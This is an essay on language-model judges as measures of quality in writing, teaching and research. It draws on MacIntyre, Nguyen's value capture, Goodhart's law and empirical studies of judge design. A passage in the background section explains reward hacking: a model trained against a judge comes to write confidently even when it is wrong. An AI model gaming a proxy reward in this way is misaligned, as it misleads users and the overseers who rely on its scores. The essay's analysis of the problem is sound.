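# Language-model judges as measures of quality in writing, teaching, science and deliberation

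## Background: practices, metrics and language-model judges

A model judge is a language model used to score, rank or criticize a piece of work, such as a school essay, a lesson transcript, a grant proposal or the record of a public debate. Institutions that wanted to assess thousands of such works used to have to either pay experts to read them, which is slow and expensive, or rely on something that usually goes along with quality, such as test scores or citations. A language model can read each work in full and give a verdict with reasons, in seconds and at low cost.

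Whether that verdict can serve as a measure of the work's quality depends partly on the model, but also on what quality in such activities consists of and on what happens to people once somebody scores their work. Philosophers, historians and sociologists were studying the last two questions long before anyone built a model judge, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### Practices and their internal goods

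In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from his book *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) defined a "practice" as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards obtain goods that belong to the activity itself, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess and architecture are practices in this sense, but tic-tac-toe is not, and neither is bricklaying, which is only a skill that serves architecture.

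MacIntyre imagines an adult who wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who would much rather have candy. The adult offers 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for a win, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. The child therefore plays and tries to win. But as long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat whenever cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes the child will at some point discover what chess has to offer, which he describes as a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. From then on, cheating would deprive the child of what he or she is playing for.

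Candy is an external good, and so are the money and prestige that adult players can win. External goods are connected to chess only by accident, since people can always get them in other ways. Typically, the more of them one person has, the less there is for everyone else. The skill and the imagination are internal goods. When someone finds a new way to excel at a practice, everyone who takes part in it benefits.

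MacIntyre had two reasons for calling these goods internal. First, people can describe them only in terms of chess or a very similar game. Second, people recognize them only through the experience of taking part, so outsiders without that experience are incompetent to judge them. But MacIntyre allowed that someone who has never painted may become competent to judge painting by learning systematically what painters have to teach. A newcomer to a practice has to start by accepting the best standards so far, but these stay open to criticism, and the goals of the practice change over its history.

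Practices need institutions, as chess needs clubs and physics needs laboratories. Institutions deal in external goods because they have to raise money and hand out rewards and positions, and MacIntyre thought this left every practice vulnerable to the acquisitiveness of the institution that sustains it. Metrics play no part in his argument, but it can be extended to them. The people who allocate an institution's money and status often cannot judge the practice's internal goods, and a score lets them decide anyway.

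MacIntyre's list of practices includes the sciences, the arts and politics in Aristotle's sense, which covers research, writing and, with some stretching, public deliberation. In a 2002 dialogue with the philosopher Joseph Dunne, MacIntyre denied that teaching is a practice, arguing that teachers serve the practices they teach. Dunne disagreed. Their disagreement matters little for assessment, because either way teachers learn what a good lesson looks like largely from teaching and from other teachers, and an outsider working from numerical data will miss a lot of it.

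### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) defines value capture by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. The person is in a setting, often an institution, that supplies an explicit and usually simplified expression of some value, such as a score. That expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen's opening example is a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a European holiday with friends. They would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's target.

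The definition of value capture applies whether or not the person consented. Many people buy a step counter because they want the count to motivate them to walk more. Groups can undergo value capture too, as when a philosophy department comes to guide its decisions by the student evaluation scores its university collects.

Many people use metrics without this happening. A walker might aim at a step count for a few months, then ask whether the walking has made life better, and drop the target if it has not. Someone who hopes to work for immigration reform might consult law school rankings because a well-known degree brings influence, but still pick a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better. Both people check the number against their own richer values and are prepared to overrule it. Nguyen also describes a halfway state, "application capture", in which people still describe their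 values as before but use the metric to decide every particular case. An academic may sincerely say that understanding is what matters, then use an article's citation count to judge whether it succeeded. This kind of capture is hard to detect because asking people what they value would not reveal it.

Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. It gives people clarity, motivation and values that others can easily understand. But he argues that these values fit people's lives less well, because people tend to do better when they adjust their goals in light of how life under those goals is going, and nobody can adjust how a Fitbit counts steps. He doubts that institutions can solve this by finding better metrics. Institutions need metrics to be narrow, standardized and rigid, and these properties make them poor values for a person or a small community to adopt.

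### The law school rankings

His main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. On their account, American law schools pursued different missions before the rankings. Some concentrated on legal scholarship, others on the corporate world, and others on serving disadvantaged people nearby. Applicants read about schools, talked to people and visited, and choosing a school often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. The rankings put every school on one list, based mainly on the grades and admission-test scores of the entering class and the employment rate of the graduating one. Work for the local community didn't affect a school's rank, so a school that concentrated on it slid down the list and quickly lost donations and applications. Most schools gave up their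 original missions.

Nguyen distinguishes value capture from perverse incentives. A dean who despised the rankings still had to chase them because of perverse incentives, but the dean's own values may not have changed. The applicants are a clearer case of value capture. Some cared about rank because employers did, but Espeland and Sauder, who studied online discussions among prospective students, found that most seemed to care about rank directly and took the "best" school to be the highest-ranked one. This may overstate the share of all applicants who thought this way, since people who discuss their applications online are probably keener on rankings than the average applicant.

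Later events fit what Nguyen wrote about the deans. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced their withdrawal from the rankings. Harvard's dean, John Manning, said that the school could not reconcile its principles with the methodology and incentives of the rankings, according to Fortune's *Yale Harvard law schools dump U.S. News school rankings* (2022). The rankings had not entirely replaced the school's values, since Manning still had principles to appeal to. The publisher replied that it had to hold law schools accountable for the education they provide, which is a reasonable aim.

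More than 60 schools joined the boycott, but leaving was difficult because U.S. News changed its method so that it no longer needed their cooperation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*. The new formula relies more on data that schools report each year to the American Bar Association. Top schools have very similar bar passage and employment rates, so small changes in either can now produce large shifts in rank, as The American Bazaar pointed out. In April 2026 Yale dropped to second, having held first place since the rankings began in 1990. Even one place can affect a school's brand, the columnist David Lat said in Bloomberg Law's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings* (2026). A difference that reflects almost nothing about the teaching can therefore still harm a school. The legal scholar Derek Muller defended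 the rankings, telling Bloomberg Law that they give a rough sense of which tier a school belongs to, which is useful to an applicant who knows no lawyers.

### Legibility and Goodhart's law

The list was useful because it made law schools legible. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott calls something legible when outsiders without local knowledge can read it, compare it with other things and add it up. His model case is scientific forestry, which began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Foresters drew up tables that described a forest by the timber it would yield and left out nearly everything else that lived there or that villagers used it for. Later they planted new forests to match the tables, with a single species in straight rows. The first harvests were good, but later ones were much worse.

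Land measurement shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Nguyen, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995), describes how the English once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and judging its size took local knowledge. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant office can administer land in acres, but it can no longer tell from the measurement whether the land will feed a family. Porter argues that officials accept this loss because people who share little background can still understand numbers, and that officials use numbers most when outsiders distrust their judgement.

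A legible measure may do little harm until people have a strong reason to influence it, and Goodhart's law concerns what happens then. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

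Goodhart's law and value capture often occur together, but either can occur alone. The couple with the Fitbits presumably had accurate step counts throughout their holiday, but what they cared about changed. When the child cheats at chess for candy, winning no longer measures skill, but the child's values haven't changed, since the child only ever wanted candy. An institution that introduces a measure has to consider both problems, and a remedy for one may make the other worse. A more accurate measure may hold up longer as a target, but people may also mistake it more easily for what it measures.

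### What a model judge is

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. To use one as a judge, someone writes instructions for the task, called a prompt, and attaches the work. The prompt may include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights, that the judge applies one by one. Without a rubric, the judge assesses the work as a whole. The output is a score, a preference between two pieces of work, a written critique, or some combination of these. For example, a university could ask the judge to mark a history essay out of ten, choose the better argued of two essays, or identify only the weakest step in an essay's argument. These forms have different strengths, and judges have biases that users need to test for.

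People use language models as judges in three ways. The simplest is evaluation, such as grading a school's essays or checking whether a company's new tutoring system is better than its old one. The second is selecting among outputs. For example, a language model writes fifty drafts, and the user sees only the one the judge scores highest. The third is reinforcement learning, where the judge supplies the reward.

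Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. A model that is learning to write essays produces several attempts at one assignment, and the judge scores each of them. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with other assignments many thousands of times. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, because the training relies only on the scores. Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality they want. In mathematics or programming, a developer can often check the final answer or run the code instead of using a judge. No existing program can check in this way whether an essay is good, which is much of the appeal of model judges.

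An error in the judge matters more in some of these uses than in others. If a judge slightly overrates essays with a confident tone, some confident essays will get better marks than they should in evaluation. A user who keeps the draft the judge rates highest out of fifty will tend to get a confident one. In reinforcement learning, each round of training makes the confident tone more common, until the model may write that way about everything, including things it is wrong about. This is called reward hacking, a form of Goodhart's law in which the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It happens much faster in training than in institutions such as law schools.

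Developers wanted a reward of this kind before they had one. In an interview for Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), Nguyen recalled a conference six or seven years earlier where machine-learning experts described their work on the first systems for making art. When he asked how they defined good art, they said they were using hours of engagement from a Netflix database. Nguyen objected that this measured addiction. They answered that if he could show them a large database with a better metric for good art, they would use that instead, but he did not think there would be one.

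A model judge might be a better metric because it can assess the film or essay itself (or at least a transcript) instead of counting hours. It could also assess how well a law school carries out its own stated mission, which the *U.S. News* formula never attempted. But an institution would probably still want one score per school, comparable across schools, and deans would soon learn what raises it. Does a judge that reads the work avoid the limits of simple metrics, or will people learn to optimize for its scores too?

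## Deciding what a judge that reads can and cannot recover

In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Nguyen argues that even well-chosen metrics leave a lot out, because data can travel between institutions only after somebody has stripped out the context. His example is his own grading, in which each student essay gets paragraphs of written comments and a letter grade. In the comments he can judge an ambitious paper by its originality and a paper explaining Aristotle by its rigor, write differently for a future journalist and a future nurse, and refer to class conversations that an outsider wouldn't follow. A distant dean or employer can do very little with these comments but can use the grade, because everyone understands it and it can be averaged with other grades.

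Institutions also want what he calls mechanical objectivity, meaning that anyone with the right training can repeat a procedure and get about the same result. The legal standard for drunk driving is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although some people are impaired at lower levels and others only at higher ones. The law is concerned with impairment, but it uses blood alcohol because any officer with a breathalyzer can measure it. According to the sociologist Jennifer Lena, whom Nguyen cites, Congress worried about nepotism in the National Endowment for the Arts, so it imposed ticket sales as a measure, which required no knowledge of art.

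A model judge seems to avoid this trade-off. It can apply the same procedure to every essay without needing simple criteria, and it can consider the assignment and the student's stated goals along with the essay. There is some evidence for this advantage. *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (Thelwall, 2025) reports that in most fields, language models' quality predictions for journal articles correlate more strongly with expert judgements than citation-based indicators do. The comparison is fair because many evaluators would otherwise use citations. But it tests how well one number predicts another, and doesn't show how much of what the experts thought about an article was reflected in their rating.

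### Four places where meaning drops out

Meaning can be lost at four points between a piece of work and a decision about it: what the judge reads, the standard it applies, what it outputs, and how people use the output. Suppose an arts council is choosing which theater companies to fund. If it goes by ticket sales, almost everything is lost at the first point, because the council learns nothing about what happened on stage. A model judge could read the scripts, the reviews and each company's account of what it was trying to do. That would be a very large improvement, though a script leaves out the acting.

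A model judge may also apply a better standard than ticket sales, which reward popularity in every kind of theater. It could assess a puppet show for small children as a puppet show, if it is instructed to and has learned enough about puppetry. Nguyen points out that nobody has generic expertise in art criticism, since knowing jazz gives a critic no insight into indie video games. A language model is trained on criticism of both, so it may come closer to such expertise than any one person. The council would have to check how close it comes in a particular art.

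The judge then outputs a score, such as 7 out of 10, and the council enters it in a spreadsheet, sorts the column and funds the companies at the top, as it did with ticket sales. The score may be far more accurate, but the council still bases its decision on only a number.

Attaching the judge's reasons to the score may not help much. Nguyen's university database has a box for notes beside each grade, but he says little sign of these notes remains by the time senior people see their benchmarks. In *Value Capture*, he gives a larger example, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the index published a long report alongside it and clearly called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to move up the list, even though no concrete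 reward depended on it.

### Two essays that both get seven

A judge could reasonably give 7 out of 10 to each of two history essays about a failed strike. One proposes a new explanation but supports it with sources the writer has read carelessly. The other sets out the existing explanations accurately and weighs the evidence for each, but adds nothing of its own.

A ten-point score can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information, and only if all ten scores are equally common. If the judge gives half of all essays a 7, a quarter a 6 and a quarter an 8, the score carries 1.5 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter, so a 200-word critique carries roughly a thousand bits. That figure overstates the critique's useful content, since many of those bits encode wording, and some critiques are mostly padding. But the critiques of these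 two essays would hardly share a sentence. The writers could learn from them, but not from the 7, that one needs to go back to the sources and the other needs to risk an argument.

A rubric recovers some of the difference. Suppose the judge scores originality and rigor separately, giving the first essay 9 and 5 and the second 5 and 9. The scores now show that the essays differ, and five such criteria could carry up to 16.6 bits. But producing a single ranking requires combining the criteria, and the result depends on their weights. With equal weights, both essays get 7 again. With 60% of the weight on originality, the first gets 7.4 and the second 6.6, and with 60% on rigor, they swap places. No fact about the essays determines which weights are right, and a newspaper looking for columnists would want different ones from a court looking for clerks.

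### Using critiques that do not add up

Some decisions don't require adding anything up. A teacher deciding what to tell one student needs the critique but not the score. The difficulty starts when an institution wants totals or comparisons, for example to find out whether this year's students write better than last year's, or to choose which 50 of 2,000 applicants should get scholarships.

Social scientists already have a method for the question about students' progress, called qualitative coding. A researcher writes a "code", which defines some feature of a text in perhaps a paragraph, and trained assistants then score how strongly each text shows that feature, for example from 0 to 3. But every study needs a new code, and usually an expert to write it. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models write the codes as well as apply them,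 with human coders checking a sample.

The larger aim of Kommers and colleagues is to let institutions use "thick description", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for an account of behavior that includes the context that gives it meaning. One example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of these trades would show which objects were exchanged, but not that they symbolized achievement and social standing. They argue that institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only people could write or interpret thick ones and there were never enough people, a shortage that language models ease.

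A university that kept its critiques could ask in March how many first-year essays misread their sources, and in June how many took no position at all. Each answer is a number that leaves out nearly everything else, but the university can choose its questions after seeing the work and return to the critiques when it thinks of another. Ordinary classification doesn't allow this. The International Classification of Diseases has separate categories for falls from a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode, but it puts falls from haystacks, embankments and trees into a single "other" category, as Nguyen notes from the work of Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. A rural health service can't recover the difference from the coded records, though it could have done so from the original accounts if it had kept them.

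This flexibility makes results harder to compare, because the codes will differ between universities and may change from year to year. An institution can fix the codes to keep results comparable, but it would then be using a rubric again.

Scholarships are harder, because the decision is which 50 applicants to put above everyone else. The critiques could help people discuss what mix of students the university wants, perhaps some original writers and some careful ones, but sorting a column of scores is much quicker than having that discussion. *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, a co-founder of the journal *Ergo*, who would be glad to see AI end the journal system. Weisberg has no doubt that deans will then "find some other way to count our beans". He is joking more than forecasting, but *U.S. News* did something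 similar when it changed its formula after law schools stopped cooperating.

### Thick models of value

The most ambitious reply is that information about what people value doesn't have to be lost as it moves up through institutions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" at a social media platform, then ad impressions, then quarterly revenue. They propose "full-stack alignment", which means jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. They think this requires "thick models of value", structured representations that distinguish values from passing wants and record why a value matters, how it relates to others and where it applies.

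A model judge with a well-written prompt would not satisfy them. They regard values written as plain text as thin too, because the text alone doesn't specify how its terms relate. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. The model has to reinterpret the instruction in each new case, and nobody can verify in advance how it will. An instruction to "reward good writing" has the same problem.

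Their main example of a thick model is moral graph elicitation, developed by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing how ChatGPT should respond in a hard case, such as helping a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The procedure filters out slogans and anything that is only a means to something else. Some people who first wanted a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" found on reflection that they cared about whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and these judgements form a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

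Something similar might work for essays. History teachers could describe what they attend to when they read, and decide when a fair account of the sources matters more than a new thesis and when it matters less. The judge would then have a standard that included the teachers' reasons and exceptions, and it could report which parts of the standard an essay met. The standard would no longer be open to the charge of thinness, and neither would the output if the university kept the report. This is still a proposal, and Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical". The 89% shows that people found the procedure fair, not that the graph captured what they value.

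Their approach looks weakest in how people would use its output. One application is a "market intermediary", an AI agent that would contract with companies on behalf of large groups of consumers. It would pay each company according to how much the company contributed to its customers' flourishing, as the customers understand it. Edelman and colleagues argue that such an agent could assess qualitative outcomes that were previously too costly to measure. Perhaps it could, but however rich the assessment, the payment is a single number, and a fitness company would want to know what raises it. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions.

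### What a better model could fix

Better models will reduce only some of the limits of model judges. Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from his book *The Score* (2026), writes that large-scale data collection works best for qualities that are stable between contexts, that people can count mechanically, and that involve no value decision. Antibiotics suit it well because they work on most human bodies and a laboratory can measure the disappearance of bacteria. Essay quality fits all three conditions poorly. A capable model judge makes the first two less important, because it can take context into account and exercise something like skill, but judging an essay still involves a value decision.

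This helps answer the objection that a single model imposes a single standard everywhere. Nguyen's comments vary with the student, and a judge's comments can too, if it knows what the student is trying to do. Nguyen reports the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's argument that even the health of a knee depends on its owner's interests. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain in later life for a chance at a medal in two years, while Nguyen wants knees that will let him keep climbing, and falling onto mats, well into his sixties. A doctor who knows both patients can advise each of them well, and a good enough model probably could too. But neither could produce a single ranking of knees that suited both patients. When an institution demands one list, somebody has to choose the standard, and a more capable judge will only apply that standard more accurately.

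Kommers and colleagues also worry that a system might be said to have escaped standardization when it has only made the standardization harder to see. A judge could mention each student's goals in a fluent critique and still base every verdict on the same few preferences.

Practitioners know things that they can't put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. A judge that learned from text can still pick up some of this knowledge, because it may show in experts' verdicts, and a model can learn from those. Language models learned English grammar from the writing of people who mostly couldn't have explained it. Fox (2026), in *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, applies this idea to medical notes that AI systems write from consultations. Fox argues that detecting a difference between the consultation and the note is a separate task from judging whether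 the difference matters, and that judging its importance depends on expertise that is tacit, contextual and changing. Fox recommends giving the automated judge examples from experts. This view is sensible, though Fox has a commercial interest in it because Fox's company, Composo, sells evaluation tools.

Examples can't give a judge information that nobody recorded. To work out how much land made a hide, the amount needed to support a household, an assessor had to know how many fish were in the rivers and deer in the woods, and how much those numbers might change in a drought year. A lesson transcript usually doesn't show the facial expressions of students who didn't speak. In such cases, better records would help much more than a better model reading the same records.

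MacIntyre's view that people recognize a practice's internal goods by taking part in it raises a different problem, since a language model doesn't take part in any practice. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes participating in norms, which requires experience, intentionality and accountability, from being a tool that people use within their practices. On this view, a model's apparent competence comes from the people who wrote its training text. This may matter less than it seems for judging finished work, because a judge that reliably agreed with good historians would be useful even if its judgments all derived from human writing. It would be least reliable on good work of a new kind that practitioners had not yet written about. A better model might judge such work well too, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish that without asking practitioners.

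Some of what people value about an essay does not appear in the finished text. Suppose two students hand in essays of the same quality. One spent three weeks in an archive and changed her mind twice, and the other had a language model write the essay in a minute. A judge that sees only the texts has no basis for telling the students apart, however capable it is. The university could recover some of this information by collecting drafts or interviewing the students, but it would then be assessing the students more than the essays.

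People also come to value different things in the same practice over time. A friend taught Nguyen to appreciate jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she valued in it. A judge might introduce newcomers to a practice as the friend did. But if they keep accepting the judge's standard unchanged, they never develop their own sense of what is good, which is a form of value capture.

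### Objectivity laundering

The value decision that no model can remove is also easy to hide. Nguyen calls hiding it "objectivity laundering". Someone decides what counts as success, puts that decision through exact calculations, and presents a result that looks like plain fact. In one form, "burying the values", the decision sits deep inside the calculation. A 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the National Park Service valued recreation at 12.5 cents per visitor per day. The figure had no objective basis, but the accounting built on it made the result look objective. In the other form, the "objectivity bait and switch", someone replaces a complex quality with a simpler, objective one, as when people treat losing weight as getting healthy.

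Nguyen uses wine to illustrate the switch in an expert practice. Professional tasters score wines on a hundred-point scale, and they taste without food to keep the scores stable. But many drinkers enjoy wine largely for how it goes with a meal, and a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be hard to taste next to a peppery steak. Because high scores sell wine, many winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that do well in official tastings but usually add little to a meal. Tasters with perfect palates would have had the same effect, because the problem was the decision to taste without food.

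Institutions can use a model judge to launder values in both ways. If there is a rubric, the prompt contains the weights for originality and rigor. Without one, the value decisions are embedded in the training text and in the developer's choices about which answers to reward, and nobody can simply read them off. *U.S. News* at least lists the components of its formula. The switch happens when an institution starts to define good writing as whatever the judge rates highly. Better models may make this worse, because people will have more reason to trust the score and less reason to ask about the decisions behind it.

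The judge's written reasons offer some protection, because a student can dispute a reason more easily than a score of 7. But the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that produced its score. The institution would help more by publishing the prompt with the name of whoever approved it, and by showing how the ranking changes when the criteria are weighted in other reasonable ways.

### One judge in place of many

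Most of these limits apply to human experts too. Nguyen's letter grades carry no more information than a model's would, and the wine tasters were people. Nguyen also concedes that narrative methods allow personal biases and that trusting local experts can lead to corruption, which was what worried Congress about arts funding. Human judges also get tired, unlike artistic gymnastics' Judging Support System, which can identify nearly 2,000 elements with roughly 90% accuracy, according to the media outlet CAFE. Human judges missed a disputed leap in Jordan Chiles's Olympic floor routine, and CAFE asserts that AI would automatically have credited it and so saved her bronze medal. That claim is too confident, given that the system gets about one element in ten wrong.

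A bigger change comes from replacing many judges with one. When several people mark an essay, their quirks partly cancel out. If each reader's error has standard deviation σ, and any two readers' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n readings has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Suppose σ is one point. Averaging nine independent readers (ρ = 0) reduces the standard deviation of the error to a third of a point. Averaging nine readings by the same model, with an illustrative ρ of 0.8, reduces it only to 0.91, and more readings could never bring it below 0.89.

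The effect on one writer can be larger. Suppose one editor in five would love an unusual short story. If the writer sends it to ten editors who judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will love it. If all ten rely on the same model, and it has a one-in-five chance of rating the story highly, the writer's chance falls to 20%. The ten editors would also argue with one another about such stories, which helps keep the standards of a practice open to criticism.

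An institution could cheaply restore some of this variety by having several models judge each essay, or by telling one model to read it as a journalist and then as a historian. This would vary the standard more than the errors, since different models learn from much the same text. A model judge is also easier to test than a person, because a tester can submit the same essay twice with only the student's name changed, and the first reading won't affect the second.

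People learn what a good essay is partly by judging other people's essays. If a history department stopped reading its students' work, after some years few of its members would be able to tell whether the language model's judgments were right.

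## Building the judge and checking it against practitioners

A history department that wants a model judge for its essays has to decide what form the verdicts will take, which criteria the judge will apply, how many judges to use and whose opinions they should match. It should then compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who know the work, which most users don't do. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Among those from 2025, 46% used model judges, but only 16% compared the judges with human evaluators.

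### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge gives each essay a score. Scores let the department compare this year's essays with last year's, and mark a late essay without rereading the others. But a judge may use very few of the available scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. The top response tied with at least one other 99% of the time, so the choice of a best response was usually random.

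In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two essays and picks the better one. On the same pairs of responses, comparisons almost always produced a preference, and they showed real differences that the tied scores had missed. But comparisons don't always order work better than single scores do. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traced their advantage on academic papers to where the single scores fell on the scale, and the advantage disappeared after adjusting for this.

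Comparisons don't measure how good the essays are. The better of two bad essays still wins, so the department could not tell whether standards had fallen. Comparisons also seem to give superficial features more influence. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), irrelevant features that judges favor flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each essay i a strength θᵢ and assumes that essay i beats essay j with probability 1/(1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)). A program then finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins. This works poorly when the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that such cycles are common among model judges. A cycle may be a mistake, or the judge may have valued originality in one pair and rigor in another, which the final ranking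 would hide.

Comparing every pair of n essays in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls per judge, as *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For 2,000 scholarship applicants, that is nearly four million calls, compared with 2,000 if the judge scores each essay on its own. A sizeable institution would have to compare only a sample of the pairs.

A rubric shows which criteria an essay met, but it leaves out any quality that nobody wrote down. Its design also affects the results. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between judges and people rose by about 20 percentage points when each criterion was scored yes or no, without partial credit. Part of that gain is automatic, because two raters agree by chance more often with two options than with three. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the material in the rubric affected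 the scores, and correcting for order changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases even for the least biased judge. Judges can also be too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the items that experts marked as unmet, but also rejected items that the experts had accepted.

### General or task-specific criteria

A university could use a general rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning to compare results across subjects such as history and biology. But a capable judge probably considers these criteria anyway. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models a rubric with these criteria and 400 pairs of chatbot answers, and the rubric changed their agreement with people by between −1 and +2.2 percentage points.

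The separate scores may also be less informative than they appear. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that model judges track overall quality fairly well, but their agreement with people drops sharply on specific criteria such as fluency. If a judge's clarity score mostly reflects its general impression of the essay, the department's five scores largely repeat a single measurement.

With task-specific criteria, a judge can check whether a student writing about a failed strike noticed that the union's newspaper was a partisan source. *PRBench* (2025) used criteria that experts wrote for professional tasks, and its best judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the department would have to write new criteria for every assignment and could no longer compare scores between assignments. A judge using criteria written in advance may also penalize a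 student who shows that the assignment's question was the wrong one to ask.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether a language model could improve rubrics by clarifying them without any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. A vague criterion can be read in several ways, and making it precise helps only if somebody picks the reading that practitioners have in mind. The paper also cites earlier findings that representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tend to help, while more complex rubrics do worse. The department's teachers are the obvious people to supply the examples.

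### One judge or several

When several judges grade the same essays, their disagreements show the department which verdicts are doubtful, and it can send those essays to a teacher. A single judge doesn't provide this information, and the department loses it if it keeps only the judges' average or majority vote.

A majority vote of several judges can agree with experts less often than the best judge does alone. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority of three judges agreed with experts 69.2% of the time, while the best of the three agreed 75.3% of the time. The choice of judges also affects the panel's verdicts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) built panels of open models from four developers and found that changing the mix of developers changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

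More elaborate schemes adjust the judges' ratings before combining them. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull the ratings of ten judges towards their consensus. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, although the network was trained without human labels. This works if the judges' biases point in different directions and partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce a preference for wordy answers if most of the judges shared it, and that it may make an unusually good judge slightly worse.

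### Whose judgements count

The department could compare the judge's ratings with those of its professors, its teaching assistants, its students or the employers who hire them, and a judge that agreed with one group might not agree with another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. If MacIntyre is right that people learn to recognize a practice's internal goods by taking part in it, the raters should be practicing historians, or people whom historians have taught to read as they do.

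Many tests use much weaker standards. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to label 400 pairs of answers, excluded one researcher for failing quality criteria they had set in advance, and kept the 266 pairs on which the other two agreed. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, and their main result doesn't depend on them. But a department that tested its judge only on essays its teachers agreed about wouldn't learn how well it grades the difficult ones.

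### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a judge and a teacher each compare many pairs of drafts, in which A is always the revised draft and B the original. Both prefer A in 80% of cases, and they agree in 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would still choose A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both would choose B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their 80% agreement is only 12 percentage points above the 68% expected by chance.

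Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

The judge achieved three-eighths of the possible improvement over chance. A program that always answered A would also agree with the teacher 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. If the judge and the teacher had each preferred A in half the cases, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

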